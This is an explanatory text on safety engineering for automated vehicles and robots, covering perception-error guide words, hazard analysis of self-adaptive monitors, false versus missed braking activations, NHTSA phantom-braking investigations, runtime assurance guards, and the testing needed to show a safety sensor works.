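| Early | It operates while the driver still has plenty of time to steer round a parked van | The sudden stop surprises the driver behind |
| Late | It operates half a second after it should | The car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided |
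| Wrong value | It brakes at half strength, or far harder than necessary | The car doesn't stop in time, or standing passengers in a shuttle fall over |

Suppose a car at 50 km/h has just enough room to stop for a pedestrian if it brakes at 7 m/s². If it brakes half a second late, it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. If it brakes on time but at half strength, the impact speed is about the same. A requirement that the car "shall brake for pedestrians" would allow both failures, so developers also need to specify timing and strength.

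In one worked example, Molloy and McDermid trace each failure of radar-based emergency braking to the measurements behind it. The car brakes too early if it overestimates its closing speed or underestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and too late if it underestimates the speed or overestimates the distance. A single faulty radar can therefore cause both missed and false activations, depending on the direction of its error. They also consider intermittent braking. A driver who has experienced many false activations may stop trusting the system and ignore it.

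One of the analysts' detailed worksheets reverses the effect of a distance error, listing early braking when the car overestimates the distance. The summary worksheet lists the effect correctly. The guide words prompted the analysts to consider the error, but the analysts still had to work out its effect themselves, so it is worth having a second person check each row.

### Guide words for perception errors

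Molloy and McDermid developed their method because the guide words for ordinary software assume fairly simple data, such as a single number. A camera image contains far more information, so they went back to the longer list from the chemical industry and adapted it. They apply the adapted guide words at the point where the system passes its picture of the world to the software that makes decisions. The table shows seven of their ten guide words, mostly with real examples.

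| Guide word | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | The system misses something relevant | A detector misses pedestrians whom trees or other people partly hide |
| As well as | It reports something that isn't there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a lorry crossing the road |
| More | It reports too many things | A system for guiding aircraft along taxiways picks up joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines |
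| Other than | It assigns the wrong class | A Tesla interprets the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | It gets a direction wrong | A pedestrian who is approaching appears to be walking away |
| Late | It recognises something too late | Uber's test car in Tempe recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent |
| Intermittent | Its output keeps changing | The same car's software kept reclassifying the woman it was about to hit |

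The other three are "less", "part of" and "early". Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that several of the ten overlap and may eventually reduce to false positives and false negatives. They added "intermittent" themselves because real perception systems had failed that way.

An error in the system's picture of the world isn't always a hazard. The lorry in the clouds would probably have caused no harm, because it would have disappeared as the car moved. The amber moon is more worrying, because drivers behind would have had no reason to expect the car to slow down for it. Analysts therefore have to apply the guide words to a specific scenario, with a type of road, a goal and a description of what should happen.

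They then take one piece of information at a time, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. For each guide word, they record the error, the hazard, its consequences on different kinds of road, its possible causes and any new safety requirement. For example, "reverse" would make the distance negative, as if the other vehicle were behind the car. A forward-facing radar can't detect anything there, so the software should reject the reading. Even requirements that may seem obvious are worth writing down. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it didn't respond to "impossible" values.

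The method examines one type of sensor at a time and leaves failures that affect several sensors at once to further study. A trial began on a small delivery robot in a university building. The method has been shown to be usable on a car, but its results haven't been compared with those of other methods.

### When the monitor causes the harm

Some safety capabilities monitor another part of the system and change its settings. For example, the delivery robot might lower its own speed limit when a sensor is dirty. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) call the monitored part the managed system and the part that monitors and adjusts it the managing system. They point out that nearly all earlier methods covered only hazards in the managed system, on the assumption that the managing system would adjust it correctly.

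Their extension of STPA treats the managing system as a set of controllers that monitor, analyse, plan and carry out changes, using a shared store of knowledge. Analysts consider each controller's commands in the same way as a command to the brakes. Applied to the robot's speed limit, this could lead to the following entries:

- The monitor reports the dirty sensor ten minutes late, and the robot keeps its normal speed in the meantime.
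- The analyser uses a table of detection ranges from an older sensor and chooses a limit that is too high.
- The planner can't find a speed that satisfies both the delivery schedule and the safety limit, so it sends no change at all.
- The part that carries out changes sets the new limit for driving forwards but not for reversing.

Diemert and Weber found similar problems in published designs. An underwater vehicle with an inaccurate model of how speed affects its sensors could speed up and record bad data. In a wireless sensor network, conflicting goals could leave the planner without a plan, so security staff would never learn of an incident. Even a monitor that changes nothing can cause harm if it requests data so often that it takes processor time from a controller's critical tasks.

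They classify adaptations by how much assurance is possible in advance. Some don't affect safety functions. Others choose from settings that are safe in all conditions, choose from settings that are safe only in certain conditions, or create new settings while the system is running. The robot's normal speed is safe only while its sensors are clean, so the analysts should concentrate on whether the monitor's information is accurate and up to date. If the robot could invent its own driving modes, they would also need to consider what happens when it can't find a safe one in time.

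Diemert and Weber applied the method to the network, the underwater vehicle and a simple water heater. The heater had only one hazard, excessive temperature, but they identified eight unsafe control actions for its managing system. They identified 45 for the underwater vehicle. These results show that the method can produce plausible hazards. They did the analyses themselves, and they leave open whether other analysts would get the same results or whether ordinary STPA would have found as much. They suggest testing this by giving the two methods to separate groups.

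### The robot's false stops

The entry for the floor-level sensor assumed two real demands in 10,000 hours, of which the sensor misses one in 100, and estimated the residual harm at 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. That figure covers only missed activations. Suppose the sensor also stops the robot needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one false stop in 1,000 injures someone. The added harm is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \text{ injuries per hour}$$

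False stops cause five times as much harm as missed demands. Each false stop is much less likely to injure someone than a missed demand is, but false stops are far more frequent. In 10,000 hours, the robot stops about twice for a person and ten times for nothing, so only about one stop in six is for a person.

The sensor is still worth having. Even with false stops, the fleet of 1,000 robots would injure between two and three people a year, compared with about 40 without the sensor. False stops would cause as much harm as the sensor prevents only if each robot made one about every 50 hours.

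Developers can use the same calculation to choose how sensitive to make the sensor. The figures below are illustrative.

| Setting | Demands missed | False stops per 1,000 hours | Harm from misses, per hour | Harm from false stops, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | All | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Original | 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| More sensitive | 1 in 200 | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
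| Less sensitive | 1 in 20 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The more sensitive setting misses half as many people as the original setting but more than doubles the total harm. The less sensitive one misses five times as many people as the original, yet its total harm is slightly lower. That doesn't make it the better choice, because a missed activation may mean that the robot hits the head of someone who has collapsed, while a false stop is more likely to cause a bruised shin or a spilled drink. Developers who give more weight to serious injuries will probably prefer the original setting.

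People's reactions to false stops can do more harm than the stops themselves. If five out of six stops are false, office staff may start to switch the sensor off when they are in a hurry. If the sensor is off 10% of the time, the robot has no protection for people on the floor during those hours, and the overall injury rate rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The developers should therefore log how often the sensor is off and make it hard to leave off by accident.

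### Needless braking on the road

NHTSA records show that the consequences of needless braking can vary widely. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation, opened in February 2022, into what drivers called "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The investigation covered adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not the cars' separate emergency braking. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents and no crashes.

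Drivers typically reported that their cars, travelling at motorway speeds, slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

Such braking might cause no crashes, but that depends partly on how other people drive. By a rough calculation, if a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by about 8 m. A driver following two seconds behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 60 m, but one following 5 m behind would have hit the Tesla.

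NHTSA closed the file on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, citing a "low demonstrated hazard". It added that closing the file did not rule out a defect. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity about the problem, so the numbers are an unreliable measure of how often the cars braked.

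Some of Tesla's data also matched its move to cameras alone in mid-2021. The agency's investigation of crashes in poor visibility concerns the opposite error, a failure to respond to a real object. If Tesla had analysed the change only for missed objects, or only for false ones, it could have overlooked the other kind of error.

Needless emergency braking has had worse consequences. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1.7 million Honda CR-V and Accord vehicles after 278 complaints (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Across all its sources, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injury that may relate to the problem. The wider inquiry covered nearly three million vehicles and was at the last stage before the agency can seek a recall, according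 to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*.

Honda suggested that some customers may not have properly understood the braking system and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. These accounts are compatible. If the problem depends on a particular combination of road, light and traffic, a dealer is unlikely to encounter it on a short drive. The car could also be working as Honda designed it, and the fault would then be in the specification.

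NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* file on the Honda Insight and Passport covers another 295,125 vehicles. When the agency upgraded the inquiry in January 2025, it had 475 reports, with three alleged crashes and eight injuries. An upgrade means the agency wants to investigate further, and doesn't establish that the vehicles are defective.

A false activation may be more dangerous in a Honda than in a Tesla, because emergency braking is normally harder than a cruise control slowdown. But the complaints are weak evidence of a large difference, since people are more likely to complain after a crash than after a fright, and the companies may record complaints differently. The files also don't include the number of crashes that Honda's braking prevented, so they can't show whether owners would be safer without it.

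### A simple guard over a complicated controller

One way to reduce missed activations is to add a separate, simpler guard that can override the mission controller. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and a well-known form is the Simplex architecture. Simplex combines a monitor that checks for danger, a backup controller that can keep the system safe, and a switch that transfers control. The mission controller can be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, as long as the guard is simple enough to verify thoroughly.

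The guard has to take over while the backup controller can still prevent harm. For the delivery robot, suppose the backup controller simply brakes. The guard checks the distance to the nearest object every *T* seconds, and its brakes take *t* seconds to act. It can leave the mission controller in charge only if

$$D \geq v(T + t) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *D* is the clear distance ahead, *v* is the robot's speed and *a* is its deceleration. The *T* is necessary because the guard can't intervene between checks. At 1.5 m/s, with *T* = 0.1 s, *t* = 0.2 s and *a* = 1.5 m/s², the limit is 1.20 m. If the distance is shorter, the guard brakes at once.

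This formula assumes that the mission controller holds a steady speed until the brakes act, but a faulty controller might accelerate. If the robot can gain speed at 1 m/s², the limit rises to nearly 1.6 m. The extra distance makes the guard safer but causes more false activations, because the robot will pass harmless chair legs more often at 1.4 m than at 1.1 m.

The switch back to the mission controller needs hysteresis, or the robot may lurch forward and brake repeatedly. For example, the guard could return control only when there is 2 m of clear space. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) warn that the switching behaviour may itself be a safety property. They also want designers to consider how often the backup will be in control. A robot that spends half its time under the guard's control will make few deliveries, and people may then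 ask for a weaker guard.

Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. Under current practice, if the guard meets level A, the complicated function it guards may need to meet only level C. Fenn and colleagues are convinced by the evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but they doubt that machine learning can easily benefit from this rule. The learned function would still have to meet level C, and the guard would have to detect all its dangerous failures in all operating conditions. It is unclear whether either is feasible.

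It can also be hard to keep the guard simple. A guard that measures distance needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but one that must recognise unfamiliar images is often a neural network itself, and may then be as difficult to verify as the controller it monitors.

### Shared sensors and shared power

A guard and a mission controller can fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a scanner that supplies data to both. If each failed to respond to one demand in 100 and the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. If 10% of the failures came from a shared cause, both would fail on about one in 900.

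A separate sensor avoids this, but engineers disagree about whether it is the best choice. Fenn and colleagues report that the designers of another architecture would have the guard use the mission system's sensor data, arguing that the mission system's perception will surely be better than the guard's own. Suppose a cheap separate sensor makes the delivery robot's guard miss one demand in 20, while sharing the good scanner would keep this at one in 100. With the separate sensor, both systems fail on one demand in 2,000, which is still better than one in 900 with the shared scanner. Sharing would be better only if less than about 4% of the failures had a common cause.

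The guard and the mission controller can share software and a battery as well as a sensor. If both receive images from the same software, an error in that software affects both. Fenn and colleagues point out that the shared software would have to meet the guard's level of assurance, which removes part of the saving from sharing it. A flat battery may also disable the guard, the controller and the brakes. Developers can fit a wheeled robot with brakes that need power to stay off, so that it stops if the power fails. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, the separate guard in its Tempe car, partly because of shared radar frequencies.

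Some guards correct the mission controller's information instead of taking over. One method enlarges the box that a neural network draws around each detected object, so that the box covers the whole object even if the network has placed it slightly wrong. But if the network misses a person completely, there is no box to enlarge. Larger boxes may also make a robot stop for people who are safely beside its path. Another method replaces a measurement with a worst-case value whenever the network outputs a high uncertainty. Fenn and colleagues object that a network can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, and the guard would then accept the error.

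### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

The US Air Force has had a guard of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

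Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because a recovery that broke the aircraft or flew it into another hillside would be worse than no recovery. The system should therefore stay inactive if it can't rely on its own data.

The requirement not to impede comes next because fighter pilots dive towards the ground and fly through valleys on purpose. If the system pulled up every time, pilots would switch it off, and it would then prevent no collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. By then, a pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up.

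The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. These are unusually clear successes, because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

Measuring how well the system avoids impeding pilots requires the number of nuisance activations (those that pilots consider unnecessary) per flight hour, rather than a count of saves. This rate still depends partly on judgement, because a pilot who was about to pull up half a second later may call an activation a nuisance, while an investigator may call it a save.

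The delivery robot's developers could use the same order of priorities. The guard would never brake so hard that the robot tips over, and it would wait until the last moment at which it could still stop the robot in time. This would prevent many false stops, since people often step aside before then. But the Air Force's priorities rely on a trained pilot who avoids the ground on nearly every flight, with the system as a backup. The delivery robot has no pilot, and its mission controller may not detect people on the floor. A person, unlike mapped terrain, may also move towards the robot after the guard has decided to wait.

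Uber's engineers had a similar aim in Tempe when they made the software wait one second before braking. Waiting is reasonable only if enough time remains to stop. An order of priorities can guide a design, but developers still have to calculate the harm from both kinds of error.

### Showing that the capability works

The calculation for the robot assumed that its sensor misses no more than one demand in 100. To test this, the developers could present it with a number of demands and see whether it responds to all of them. If the true probability of a miss is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.01:

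$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The developers therefore need 299 demands without a miss, or 473 demands if they have planned in advance to allow one miss. Even a good sensor can fail the test that allows no misses. One that misses only one demand in 1,000 has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 299.

At two demands per 10,000 hours, 299 demands would take about 1.5 million hours of ordinary operation. A single robot would need almost 750 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need nine months. If the sensor was only as good as the developers assumed, the fleet would probably injure about two people during the test, mostly through false stops. Changing the detection software halfway through would strictly mean starting the test again.

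False activations are much easier to measure because they happen in ordinary operation. Showing that the robot makes fewer than one false stop per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without one, which ten robots could complete in two months. Over the same 3,000 hours, the developers should expect less than one real demand, so the trial provides almost no information about missed people. They may be tempted to keep making the sensor less sensitive, since each adjustment will appear to improve the robot.

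By the same formula, the 25,900 reported incidents in the Tesla file, none of which involved a crash, imply that the chance of a crash per incident is probably below about 1 in 8,600. This assumes that the incidents are independent and that any crash would have been reported. The file covers only mild braking, so the figure would be a poor guide to emergency braking.

Developers can get 299 demands much faster by staging them. If volunteers or dummies lie in a corridor while the robot approaches, 299 five-minute runs take about 25 hours. But the result applies only to demands like the staged ones. Suppose 10% of the people the robot will encounter on the floor are wearing dark clothes, and the sensor misses all of them. If the test uses only dummies in white shirts, the sensor can pass all 299 runs and still miss 10% of real demands, which is ten times the limit. To make the same claim for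 each of ten combinations of clothing, posture and lighting, the developers would need 2,990 successful runs.

Dummies can also differ from people in ways that affect sensor readings. They may reflect laser light differently, give off no heat and stay perfectly still. Volunteers are more realistic, but they know the robot is coming, and developers can't ethically ask someone to collapse in front of a robot moving at full speed.

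Simulation allows millions of runs with different people, corridors and faults, at no risk to anyone. It is good for finding errors in the switching rule, such as a guard that takes over too late on a slope. It provides much weaker evidence about perception, because the simulated sensor detects only what its designers programmed it to detect. If they assumed that laser light always bounces back, no number of runs will reveal that the real robot could drive through a glass door.

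The developers should therefore repeat some of the staged tests in the simulator and compare the distances at which the sensor detects each person. If the results match for white shirts but differ for dark ones, they have found a fault in the simulator that running more simulations would not have revealed. Matching results support the simulator's accuracy only in the conditions they compared, so its results for smoke or a flickering light would still need a physical test.
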